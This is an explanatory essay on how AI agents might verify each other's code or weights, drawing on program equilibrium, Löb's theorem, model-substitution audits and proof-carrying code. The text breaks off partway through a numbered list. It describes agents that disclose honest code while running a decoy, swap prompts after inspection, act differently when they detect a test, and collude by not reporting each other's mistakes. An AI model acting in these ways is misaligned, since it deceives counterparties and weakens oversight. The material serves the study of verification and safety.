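# Can one AI system verify another's source code or weights? Methods of disclosure and proof

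## What one AI would have to establish about another

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation by taking actions such as sending messages, making payments or running other software. Most current agents rely on a large language model, a neural network that reads and produces text. As more firms use agents, agents with different owners have to deal with one another, and each owner would like to know beforehand how the other's agent will behave. People in that position rely on reputation, contracts and courts. Because a program determines what a computer does, one agent could also disclose its program to the other, which could study or test it before agreeing to anything.

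An AI system can easily send another a file of code or weights, but it is much harder to give evidence that the sender actually runs that file and that the file behaves as the sender says. Researchers have approached this problem through game theory, cryptography, chip design and the study of neural networks, and their methods establish different things.

### An example: sharing security data

For example, two firms might have agents, A and B, that each hold data about recent attacks on their own firm's network. Each agent can share its data or withhold it. Both firms gain if both share, but each would gain more by reading the other's data without revealing its own weak spots. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

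| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A withholds** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines that game by the ordering T > R > P > S, which here is 3 > 2 > 1 > 0. Whatever B does, A earns one more by withholding (3 instead of 2 if B shares, 1 instead of 0 if B doesn't). The same is true for B. Two agents that cannot inspect each other therefore both withhold and get 1 each, although both would prefer 2.

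Reading each other's programs can change the outcome, because A can then run a program that shares only if B's program will share too. Two such programs can form a program equilibrium, in which neither owner gains by submitting a different program. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) proved in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that the two programs need not be identical.

Suppose B claims to run a program that shares exactly when A shares, and let *q* be the probability that the claim is true. If it is false, B withholds regardless. Sharing then earns A 2*q* on average, while withholding earns 1 either way, so A should share if *q* exceeds one half. This threshold is low, but it rises quickly with the stakes. If a lone sharer lost 10 instead of getting 0, A would need *q* above 11/12, or about 92%.

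### The parts of an agent

Source code determines what an ordinary program does, but only part of what an agent with a neural network does. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents the agent at time $t$ as a pair $(\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$. Here $\theta_t$ is the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the network turns an input into an output. $\Sigma_t$ is everything around the network: the prompt (standing instructions, usually in plain language), the memory, the tools the agent can use, and the control logic that determines what happens when. The agent's behaviour depends on both, and also on the temporary state of its current task.

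The wrapper is the ordinary software that feeds the network its inputs and acts on its outputs. Engineers also call it a "harness" or "scaffold", and often count the prompt and the memory as part of it. *SIA* (2026), a paper on a system that updates both weights and wrapper, lists the parts of an agent: the model gpt-oss-120b, a fixed text that precedes every call to it, Python code that routes the model's tool requests to their handlers, and code that extracts a final answer from its response.

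The wrapper can change what B does even if the network stays the same. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the model sees only the text in its context, and the wrapper decides what enters that context next. The network inside B cannot send data itself. It can only write a request in a format the wrapper recognises, which the wrapper may or may not execute. B's firm could therefore disclose a network that always chooses to share, while a line in the wrapper discards the message. The firm could also hide an instruction in the prompt or the agent's memory, such as "agree to share, then send last year's data".

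Whoever controls the hardware can ordinarily swap the program or alter its data while it runs. Even honest operators run the same weights differently. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, documents this for commercial services that host language models. Hosts choose how much randomness to allow, whether to penalise repetition, what default prompt to add and how precisely to store the numbers, usually without telling anyone. To avoid falsely accusing honest hosts, the company had to calibrate its test against 16 to 19 legitimate configurations in each of its four experimental settings.

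Very little of this is visible in source code. The code that runs a neural network is short and generic. Two agents could run identical code and differ only in their weights, yet one might share where the other withholds. B can also disclose its weights, but A then has billions of numbers that no programmer wrote and that nobody can understand just by reading them.

### Four questions

Call the agent that makes a claim about itself the prover, and the agent that checks the claim the verifier. In the data-sharing case each agent plays both parts, since each wants assurance from the other, but it is simpler to follow B as prover and A as verifier. A has four things to find out:

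1. Is the disclosed code or model the one that runs?
2. Does it have the claimed property?
3. Is nothing else running or acting for the same owner?
4. Will it stay this way?

Answering one of these questions well can leave the others unanswered. Suppose the claimed property is that B shares whenever A does. If B is presented as a ten-line program with that rule written into it, A can easily check that the program has the property but still not know whether B is running it. If B is a large network, A may know for certain which weights it uses but be unable to predict what it will do.

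Even if A has settled both points, B's firm may run a second agent that takes A's data and sells it, or a filter that intercepts B's outgoing message. Evidence that one program is running doesn't rule out others. To rule them out, A would have to know something about the computers available to B's firm. One idea is to keep any spare computers busy with work that A can check.

The verifier would also have to establish that B does not change after the inspection. Ren and colleagues survey agents that durably modify themselves, either by retraining their weights or by editing their own prompts, memory, tools and control logic. They find that the second kind of change is typically faster and easier to reverse. B could therefore show an honest prompt during the inspection, replace it for the exchange and restore it afterwards.

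### An honest program that nobody runs

If the disclosed program is not the one B runs, every other answer A gets about it is worthless. Suppose B's firm owns two programs, *Honest* and *Decoy*, and B runs *Decoy*. *Honest* shares data whenever A does. *Decoy* sends a copy of *Honest* to anyone who asks for B's source code, but withholds data when it is time to share.

A receives *Honest*, reads it and perhaps even proves mathematically that it will share. The proof is correct, but it applies to *Honest*, and B is running *Decoy*. A shares and gets 0, and B gets 3. Questioning B first would not have helped, because *Decoy* can run *Honest* in the background and pass on its answers until the questions end. The fraud requires little more than the storage and computing time for a second program. Reading the file more carefully would not protect A, because which program a machine executes is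 a physical fact about that machine, and the program's text contains no information about where it runs.

Customers of language-model services already face a mild form of this problem. As Bruckner (2026) points out in *One Token Is Enough*, a customer names a model and receives text, but nothing in that exchange shows that the named model wrote it. A provider could save money by substituting a cheaper model. Bruckner cites an earlier audit in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the developer's reference weights. Honest hosts make many undocumented choices that could explain such mismatches, so the audit doesn't show that all 11 services committed fraud, but their customers could not have told either way. A provider can also substitute another model on only some requests, which *API-TAIL* describes as invisible in any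 single response.

### Soundness and trust roots

One important property of a check is soundness, which means that a false claim has only a very small probability of passing. The standard is absolute for formal proof systems, which Duclaux and colleagues call sound if every statement they prove is true. Most other checks have an error rate, and the rate is high for the tests available to customers of language models.

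In Bruckner's test, the verifier repeatedly asks a model trivial questions in four languages, such as to name a random number between 1 and 100. Each model's answers are skewed in a distinctive way, so the verifier can use their distribution as a fingerprint and compare it with one from a trusted source. Across 165 models the test reached an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that when the threshold is set so that both kinds of error are equally common, about 7 in 100 impostors pass and about 7 in 100 genuine models fail. *API-TAIL* examines partial substitution, which is harder to detect. In one of its main settings, where an older model secretly answered 10% of the requests, an audit of 200 requests detected the swap 33% of the time. In the other three main settings, the detection rates were 69%, 89% and 100%.

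Sending more requests can improve detection, but not if the test barely registers the difference between the models. Doubling the audit to 400 requests raised the 33% detection rate to 62%. In a different setting, where the older model ran on its developer's own platform and answered 10% of requests, the detection rate was 0.00 at both 200 and 400 requests.

Those figures also don't measure how well the test works against a prover who has studied it. Bruckner distinguishes providers who substitute a model without watching the traffic, those who recognise audit questions and send only those to the genuine model, and those who try to imitate the genuine model's answers to anything. The measured error rate applies to the first group. Against the second, Bruckner relies on drawing fresh everyday questions that look like normal use, which may work well enough against a reseller trying to cut costs.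 B is a tougher opponent because it has 3 to gain and every reason to prepare, so A needs soundness against the best strategy B could have.

The other property is the trust root, which is whatever a method requires the verifier to trust without checking, such as a chip maker or a mathematical assumption. Every method has one. In Bruckner's test, the verifier must trust that the reference fingerprint came from the real model.

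*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a scheme that checks an agent's actions without looking inside the agent. The agent works in a sealed environment, and each action is blocked unless the agent first supplies a machine-checkable proof that the action respects an agreed contract. The parties no longer need to trust the agent or each other. The paper is unusually explicit about what they must still trust: a small proof checker, the open software of the sealed environment, and the descriptions of what each tool does in the world. This could be attractive for A and B, because a contract might release each firm's data only once both sets are in custody, so the exchange would not depend on either agent's character.

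Both parties still have to confirm, though, that the sealed environment runs the software it is supposed to run. The scheme relies for this on attestation, a statement signed by a chip about which software it has loaded. The parties are in a much better position than before, because they have to verify one small public program instead of a rival's private agent. The contract also binds only what passes through the sealed environment, and if its terms don't require the data to be current and complete, the proofs won't ensure that it is.

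### How much to expect from advanced AIs

Writers on conflict between future AIs start from two different expectations, and Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* sets out the hopeful one. Rational parties can end up in fights they would all rather avoid, and two of the main causes are that they cannot reveal what they privately know and cannot bind themselves to a settlement. AGIs (AIs with roughly human breadth of ability or more) may be much better than humans at doing both. For instance, an AGI could make copies of itself and let its counterparts inspect them until they are satisfied about its commitments.

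DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) likewise expects that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. It names interpretability tools, which reveal what a network's internal computations represent and do, as one way to make these commitments verifiable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects there to be incentives to build systems that can commit credibly, for example to erasing any private information they receive, and warns that the same ability would also be useful for extortion.

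A sceptic would first ask how the counterpart could know that it got a true copy. Open-source game theory, which seems to support the hopeful view, studies games between programs that read each other's code, but it assumes that the copy is true. In the formal set-up of *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022), each agent has a source field that "will carry a valid copy" of its code. In the experiments with real language models in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the rules of the game give each program the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues, who work in the field, call full transparency "a strong descriptive assumption" and note that the literature treats it as a given feature of the environment. The theorems are still valid, but they assume that the code is authentic, and A's problem with *Decoy* is establishing whether it is.

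A second doubt concerns neural networks. The essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that early writing on AI safety often pictured advanced AIs as elegant designs with compact, explicit goals, so "checking source code" was a natural shorthand for verifying them. Systems produced by large-scale training may be as messy and opaque as brains. The essay grants that such systems might later rebuild themselves in a more legible form because legibility would benefit them. Even then, an inspector could hardly rule out that the agent had secretly changed something in its surroundings before the inspection.

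Some readers disputed the essay in the comments. One suggested that two networks with access to each other's code could test each other without understanding it. Each could run the other in invented situations, including one with a tempting chance to betray, and watch how it behaved. Another thought it at least somewhat likely that large networks will be able to verify each other's commitments by default, since scrutinising a network may turn out to be easier than hiding intentions in one. The same reader questioned the essay's example of a worm whose 302 neurons are still mostly unexplained. Biologists have the worm's wiring diagram but, as far as the reader knew, not the equivalent of its weights, so they cannot run it the way a verifier could run a network whose weights it had.

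These are good replies about the claimed property, though a copy may recognise that a temptation is staged. They don't address the worry about *Decoy*, because every experiment on a copy tests whatever B chose to hand over. Clifton doesn't treat success as assured either. Early AGIs may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can scrutinise one another. Building a more transparent successor may take too long for an agent in a race, and some facts about a complex system may take too many resources for anyone to verify. DiGiovanni's model assumes that any commitments the agents make are fully credible, but leaves open whether they can verify each other's source code.

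As AI systems become much more capable, A may find ways to verify B that people haven't thought of, but B may also find new ways to deceive A. Greater capability in general therefore favours neither side. A would do better with a check that is sound even if B is the more intelligent system.

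## What two agents can do once they can read each other's programs

Suppose A and B have solved the problem of *Decoy*, so that each holds the other's true program before either decides whether to share its data. Their firms now choose programs instead of actions. Each program takes the other's text as input and returns "share" or "withhold", and the payoffs are those in the table above.

Formally, a pair of programs $(p_A, p_B)$ is a program equilibrium if

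$$U_A(p_A, p_B) \ge U_A(p', p_B) \quad \text{for every program } p',$$

where $U_A$ is A's payoff once both programs have run, and the same must hold for B's firm. As Duclaux and colleagues show, the old outcome survives in the new game. If both firms submit programs that ignore their input and always withhold, neither gains by switching, because nothing one firm submits can make the other's program share. So the ability to read code doesn't remove the bad equilibrium, but it does add better ones.

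### Sharing only with an exact copy

Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced program equilibrium in 2004, showed this with a very short program. It compares the other program's text with its own, shares if the two are identical, and withholds otherwise. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, calls it IsMeBot, and most later authors call it CliqueBot. (A program can reproduce its own text by a standard trick known as quining.)

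If both firms submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs share, and each firm gets 2. If B's firm submits any other program instead, the texts no longer match, so A's CliqueBot withholds. B's firm then gets 1 if its program withholds and 0 if it shares, both worse than 2. The same is true for A's firm, so the pair is an equilibrium.

However, it breaks very easily. If an engineer at B's firm adds a comment to the code, a note for human readers that the computer skips, B's program still does the same thing, but its text now differs from A's by one line. Both programs find a mismatch and withhold, so each firm gets 1. Two CliqueBots written in different programming languages fail in the same way. Barasz and colleagues consider giving the program a list of acceptable texts, but somebody has to decide in advance which programs belong on the list, and each of those programs needs a compatible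 list of its own.

CliqueBot is still useful if the two firms can agree beforehand on a single text, since comparing two files takes very little computation. It doesn't help if the agents' makers had no chance to agree on one.

### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a proof about behaviour. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will share with FairBot. If it finds one, it shares; otherwise, it withholds. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs as numbers, so Peano Arithmetic can express statements about what a program will output.

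FairBot shares only after finding a proof that the other program shares with it, so as long as Peano Arithmetic is sound, no program can exploit it by withholding while FairBot shares. This gives A the kind of protection it wanted against a more capable opponent, because B can't make a false statement provable, however intelligent it is.

When FairBot meets FairBot, both programs share. This is hard to predict because each shares only if it can prove that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. Critch and colleagues asked a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what a version of FairBot with limited computing time would do against itself. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% incorrectly predicted that the search for a proof would fail and the program would defect.

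The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Here $\Box X$ means "there is a proof of $X$ in Peano Arithmetic". By Löb's theorem, if Peano Arithmetic proves $\Box X \to X$ ("if $X$ is provable, then $X$ is true"), then it also proves $X$. Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove "if $X$ is provable, then $X$ is true" only when it can prove $X$ anyway, which is surprising because the implication seems safe to assert of any statement.

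Suppose firms A and B each submit a FairBot, and the two programs have different code. Let $a$ be the statement "A's FairBot shares with B's" and $b$ the statement "B's FairBot shares with A's."

1. A's FairBot shares if there is a proof of $b$. This follows from its code, so Peano Arithmetic proves $\Box b \to a$.
2. In the same way, it proves $\Box a \to b$ from the code of B's FairBot.
3. Anyone with a proof of "$a$ and $b$" can extract a proof of $a$ and a proof of $b$. So $\Box(a \land b)$ implies both $\Box a$ and $\Box b$.
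4. Putting these together, Peano Arithmetic proves $\Box(a \land b) \to (a \land b)$.
5. This is the premise of Löb's theorem, with "$a$ and $b$" as $X$. Peano Arithmetic therefore proves "$a$ and $b$". Since the proof exists, both searches succeed, and both programs share.

The argument depends mainly on Löb's theorem. Critch and colleagues sketch how the theorem replaces an infinite chain of "A proves that B proves that A proves" with one finite sentence that refers to itself. Logicians can construct a sentence $\Psi$ that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, both programs share". Suppose $\Psi$ had a proof. Proofs can be checked mechanically, so Peano Arithmetic could also prove that $\Psi$ is provable. Combined with $\Psi$ itself, this gives a proof that both programs share, and by step 4 they then do share. So if $\Psi$ is provable, both programs share. That is exactly the content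 of $\Psi$, so $\Psi$ now has a proof, and both programs share.

None of this depends on the wording of the code. FairBots share with each other even when they are written in different programming languages, and Barasz and colleagues show that they can also use different proof systems, provided the systems have enough in common.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also shares with a program that shares with everyone, so A's firm gets 2 when it could have had 3 by withholding. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a defect in FairBot, and the higher payoff is not the only argument for their view. Programs that always withhold benefit from programs that share with everyone. Critch and colleagues suggest that a population containing a less generous program than FairBot might lose its unconditional sharers, which would make it harder for unconditional withholders to do well.

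The less generous program, PrudentBot, shares only if it finds a proof that the other program shares with PrudentBot and a second proof that the other program withholds from DefectBot, which always withholds. A program that always shares fails the second test. FairBot passes it, because FairBot withholds from DefectBot when there is no proof that DefectBot shares. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so showing that no such proof exists requires knowing that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which Gödel showed Peano Arithmetic cannot prove about itself. PrudentBot therefore runs its second search in Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. With this addition, PrudentBot shares with FairBot and with copies of itself, and still no program can exploit it.

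### Limits on the length of proofs

No computer can search through all possible proofs. Critch therefore studied a FairBot that searches only proofs of up to $k$ characters and withholds if it finds none. Critch and colleagues later named this design DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot. This bounded version is as hard to exploit as FairBot for any $k$. If $k$ is too small for the proof it needs, it withholds.

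Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length to show that two such programs share. Let $p(k)$ be a statement about the number $k$. Suppose the proof system can show, for all large $k$, that $p(k)$ would be true if it had a proof of at most $k$ characters. Then the system proves $p(k)$ for every $k$ above some threshold. If $p(k)$ is "DupocBot with limit $k$ shares with its copy", the condition holds because DupocBot shares whenever it finds such a proof, so two DupocBots share once $k$ is large enough. Critch's result also covers pairs of programs that aren't copies, as long as each shares whenever it finds a proof, within a large enough limit, that the other shares.

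Nobody has worked out how large "large enough" is. Levine (2026) lists this among the field's open problems in *Math for AI Safety* and remarks that a good explicit bound would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget".

Finding a proof could take an enormous amount of computation. The simplest search tries every string of characters in alphabetical order, so each extra character multiplies the work. An alphabet of just two symbols gives about $10^{30}$ strings of length 100. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If the programmers put the right proof first, both programs finish in a fraction of a second. That is true, but the programmers must then have worked out in advance what kind of opponent to expect. B could also send the proof with its program, since checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one.

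DupocBot also withholds from some programs that would have shared with it, when their code is too tangled for a short proof that they would share. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage because it rewards firms for writing programs that others can analyse. But requiring a short proof rules out a great deal of existing software, and no method can settle every question about every program.

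The logic also works for programs that act partly at random. Critch and colleagues describe a variant that searches for a proof that the other program shares with probability at least $q$ and, if it finds one, shares with probability $q$. When $q$ is at least one half and the search limit is large enough, two such programs both share with probability at least $2q - 1$, or 90% when $q$ is 95%.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

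CUPOD, or CupodBot, has the opposite default, cooperating unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. It never exploits a cooperating program, because it defects only against programs that provably defect against it. Two CupodBots with a large limit nevertheless defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems friendlier than DupocBot. The argument is the same as for DupocBot, with the actions exchanged. A proof that both defect would make them defect, so by the bounded Löb theorem such a proof exists, and they find it.

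Critch and colleagues draw a lesson from this for organisations as well as software. They argue that before an institution opens itself to inspection, it should replace the policy "we cooperate unless we learn that they won't" with "we cooperate once we know that they will". The first policy may work well between strangers, but it can fail when they come to understand each other.

The outcome when DupocBot meets CupodBot was unknown for several years. Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that DupocBot withholds and CupodBot shares, but they noted a gap in the symmetry argument for this. The argument is that the programs are mirror images, so they should take opposite actions, and DupocBot cannot be the one that loses out. However, both programs call the same proof checker, and the argument doesn't swap the two actions inside it. A statement about sharing might therefore have a shorter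 proof than the corresponding statement about withholding.

Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap in November 2026 by specifying a proof system in which this cannot happen. Two constants stand for the two actions, and the only axiom about them is that one equals 0 and the other 1, without fixing which. Swapping the two constants throughout any proof in this system keeps every step valid and the length the same.

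DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot shares with it, while CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot withholds from it. Exchanging the constants turns either statement into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would share and CupodBot would withhold, which is impossible because no opponent can exploit DupocBot. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot withholds by default and gets 3, while CupodBot shares by default and gets 0. This holds for every $k$, but only for proof systems with the required symmetry.

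The same team put the bounded theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months, and a reader has to examine only ten definitions to trust the results. In the process the team found a mistake in the 2022 paper about DIMCID, a program that withholds if it can prove "if I share, the other withholds". In an exercise they marked as easy, Critch and colleagues had stated that DIMCID shares with a program that always shares. In fact it withholds from everyone once its limit is large enough. If DIMCID proves the conditional, it withholds, so "I share" is false, and a conditional with a false premise counts as true. Because a proof of the conditional would make it true, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

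If specialists can misjudge a program of about five lines, a firm should hesitate to let a program handle its data just because the code looks reasonable. Machine-checked proofs are a good safeguard where they exist, but the library covers only a small set of toy programs, and the outcomes of some pairings are still unknown. One such pairing is PrudentBot, with a limit on proof length, against its own copy. To share, it must prove within that limit that another proof search with the same limit failed. Whether such a proof exists is an unsolved problem in logic. If it doesn't, the two PrudentBots withhold from each other.

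### Simulating the other program

Instead of using proofs, A could run B's program to see what it does, then copy that action. But if B's program works the same way, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on, and neither ever finishes.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a remedy in 2019. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, the program shares without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer analyse this approach further in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024).

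When two of these programs meet, each run in the chain of simulations ends the chain with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise starts another run. The probability that the chain goes beyond $n$ runs is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The average length is $1/\varepsilon$, or 20 runs when $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The last program in the chain shares, the one that simulated it copies this, and so on back to the start, so both programs share every time.

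Now suppose B's firm submits a program that always withholds. A's program shares blindly with probability $\varepsilon$, which gives B's firm 3. The rest of the time it simulates B, sees it withhold and withholds too, which gives B's firm 1. On average B's firm gets

$$3\varepsilon + 1(1-\varepsilon) = 1 + 2\varepsilon.$$

Sharing would have earned it 2, so constant withholding doesn't pay if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ it earns 1.1.

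B's firm might try something in between, such as a program that shares with probability $s$. A's program then shares with probability $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)s$. In this game a firm's payoff is 1, plus 2 if the other side shares, minus 1 if it shares itself. B's firm therefore gets

$$1 + 2\big(\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)s\big) - s = 1 + 2\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)s.$$

For $\varepsilon$ below 1/2 this rises with $s$ and reaches its maximum of 2 at $s = 1$. B's firm cannot do better than to share, so two of Oesterheld's programs are in equilibrium.

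Unlike FairBot, this program sometimes loses. Against a program that always withholds, it gets 0 with probability $\varepsilon$ and averages $1-\varepsilon$. A's firm can reduce the loss by choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$, but this makes the chains longer. Longer chains may require a lot of computation if every link is a full run of a large neural network, though still much less than a blind search for proofs. The scheme also fails with more than two players. With three, each program has two others to simulate, so it starts $2 - 2\varepsilon$ new simulations on average, and for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/2 the simulations multiply without end.

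For this to work in practice, B's program also has to behave the same way in A's simulation as in the real exchange. In the theory, it always does, because each program's only input is the other's text. But a real program might check a clock or try to reach the internet, work out that it is in a simulation, and share only there. Duclaux and colleagues make the same point about testing in general, which deters cheating only if the program cannot tell test inputs from real ones.

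### Experiments with language models

For a long time, programs that analysed each other did badly in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open 2013 tournament in which contestants' programs received each other's source code. The top three programs ignored the code and played at random. Language models have changed this because they can read unfamiliar code and write a reply to it.

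In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested how well models can read programs. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a research library and asked models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and still right 84% of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a random string. Models did worse on programs that use randomness.

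These are 2025 models, and current ones would probably score higher. The more important limitation is that the programs came from a library for researchers, whose contributors, unlike B's firm, had no reason to mislead a reader. If the 88% still held for B's program, it would be well above the one-half that A needs with the payoffs in the table, but below the 92% it would need if a lone sharer lost 10.

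The researchers then had the model Kimi-K2 write programs for both sides. In each of ten stages, each side saw the other's previous program and wrote a new one, and the two programs played a ten-round game. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing of three kinds of agent: one told only to maximise its payoff, one told to do so without deception, and one told to deceive where that helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often but didn't substantially outscore them. The researchers also modelled a population in which successful types spread. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over and persist, but in a game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers always won.

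The programs mostly stopped reading each other's code after the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple reciprocity, reacting to what the other program did in earlier rounds. Reciprocity doesn't require access to source code, so the experiment gives only limited support to the idea that reading code produces cooperation. A and B could not use reciprocity because they meet only once.

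Glass's own experiment is closer to their situation. Each strategy is a short document in ordinary English. One player, the "dictator", can split an endowment of 60 equally or take all of it, and the decision may depend on the recipient's document. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides which choice the dictator's strategy implies. Glass paired each of nine strategies as dictator with all nine as recipient, including itself, which made 81 decisions.

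Mirror, which shares if and only if the recipient would share with it, won. It scored 59.1 in total, compared with 48.1 for a strategy that always shares and 40.4 for one that always takes. The scores are sums of logarithms, so each extra unit of money counts for less. Two other models checked the original judge's 81 decisions: GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 and Claude Fable 5 with 78.

Mirror is FairBot without the proofs, so when Mirror meets itself, its rule is equally consistent with both agents sharing and both taking. Löb's theorem implies that two copies of FairBot will both share. With Mirror, the judge chose sharing, which Glass describes as "a disposition of the arena, not a property of any strategy". A would have to rely on the judge to keep making that choice, and not to be fooled by a document that B's firm wrote to mislead it.

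Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain why such experiments use code or plain language instead of weights. Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so another agent can hardly base its decision on the numbers. In their method, a language model reads the opponent's code and repeatedly rewrites its own side's code in response, using the resulting scores and error messages. They report success in several simple coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together. The players in these games largely want the same thing, so the results are little evidence of how the method would work between rivals.

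Still, this suggests a way for agents built on neural networks to use the theory. Each network could write a short program, and the firms could let those programs control the release of the data, so A and B would not need to disclose their networks to each other. A would have to understand only B's program, provided that B's network had no other way to influence the exchange.

### Which equilibrium the agents reach

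Programs that read each other can sustain many outcomes besides mutual sharing. According to a result that game theorists call a folk theorem, a program equilibrium can give the players any feasible payoffs that leave each with more than it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. In the data-sharing game, that means any feasible payoffs above 1 each. For example, A's program might share three quarters of the time if B's program always shares, and withhold from every other program. A's firm then averages 2.25 and B's firm 1.5. B's firm gets less than A's, but it would get at most 1 if it refused. B's firm could demand the reverse, and if both firms insist, both get 1. Reading each other's code lets the firms enforce an agreement but doesn't determine which agreement they make, and a firm that can publish its program first and stick to it has an advantage.

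Duclaux and colleagues took eight simple programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot, and computed all the equilibria among them. These fall into three groups. In one everybody cooperates, in another everybody defects, and in the third the players randomise and both cooperate 11 times out of 18. The team then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, whatever mixture it started from. With a set of ten programs, 97.5% did.

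That is encouraging for agents that deal with many others over a long time, but less so for two firms that choose once. Glass offers a different argument for their case. In the dictator game, everyone submitting the strategy that always takes is an equilibrium. But a player who is unsure what the others will submit has no reason to pick that strategy, because one of the conditional strategies does at least as well against every entrant and better against some. This argument holds only for the nine strategies in the pool, since someone could write a tenth that recognises a particular conditional strategy and punishes it.

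Cooperation between the agents may also be bad for their owners. Levine warns that agents able to read each other could collude against their owners in ways humans can neither match nor detect. Duclaux and colleagues chose the Prisoner's Dilemma partly for this reason. In some safety schemes, one AI system checks another's work, and the two "cooperate" if the checker doesn't report the mistakes it finds. The same kind of program that lets A and B exchange data safely could also let them agree not to report each other's mistakes.

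## Proving from source code what a program will do

FairBot shares only if it can prove that the other program will share, and the programs it faces in the theorems are a few lines long. The wrapper around a real agent can run to many thousands of lines. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. A doesn't need such a method to verify one particular program, so the theorem doesn't imply, as some writers think, that nobody can verify software of this kind.

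### Rice's theorem

A property of programs is behavioural if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input. "Releases the data when A does" is a behavioural property, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program, in finitely many steps, whether the program has that property.

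The proof starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program *M* and input *w*, whether *M* ever finishes when it runs on *w*. (If one existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to itself and then does the opposite of the answer.) Now suppose A owned a perfect checker for the property "releases the data". For any *M* and *w*, A could write a new program *T* with two steps:

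1. Run *M* on *w* and ignore the result.
2. Release the data.

*T* releases the data exactly when *M* finishes on *w*. A could therefore learn whether *M* finishes on *w* by giving the text of *T* to the checker, without running *T*. Since no procedure can determine this for every *M* and *w*, the perfect checker cannot exist.

For other properties, step 2 becomes "behave like some program that has the property". *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the proof in this general form. The proof assumes that a program that runs forever without output lacks the property. If such a program has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.

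The theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, always answers and is never wrong. It doesn't rule out a checker that may answer "don't know", or one that handles only programs of a restricted form. It also doesn't apply to a neural network of fixed size that processes an input of limited length in one pass. Such a network always finishes and has finitely many possible inputs, so a checker could in principle try them all, though in practice this would take far too much computation.

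Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to AI and conclude that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. But they point out that designers can build infinitely many provably aligned systems from a finite set of proven operations, and they argue that alignment should come from the architecture. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes this use of Rice's theorem, finding that it cannot in general settle whether a machine's traits, such as being contained or moral, are decidable.

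A never has to judge arbitrary programs, because B wants to be believed and can choose a program that is easy to prove things about, then send the proof with it. A can reject any program that comes without a proof. This policy excludes some well-behaved programs, including a few whose good behaviour no one can prove. If the proof checker is sound, it never accepts a program that lacks the required property.

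### Proof-carrying code

Operating systems faced this situation in the 1990s, when applications wanted to run their own code inside the kernel, the most privileged part of the system. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the supplier of the code should also supply a proof that it is safe. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), describes the procedure in more detail. With B as prover and A as verifier, it goes as follows:

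1. A publishes a safety policy. It lists the operations a program may perform, the condition that must hold before each one, and what must be true when the program starts and ends.
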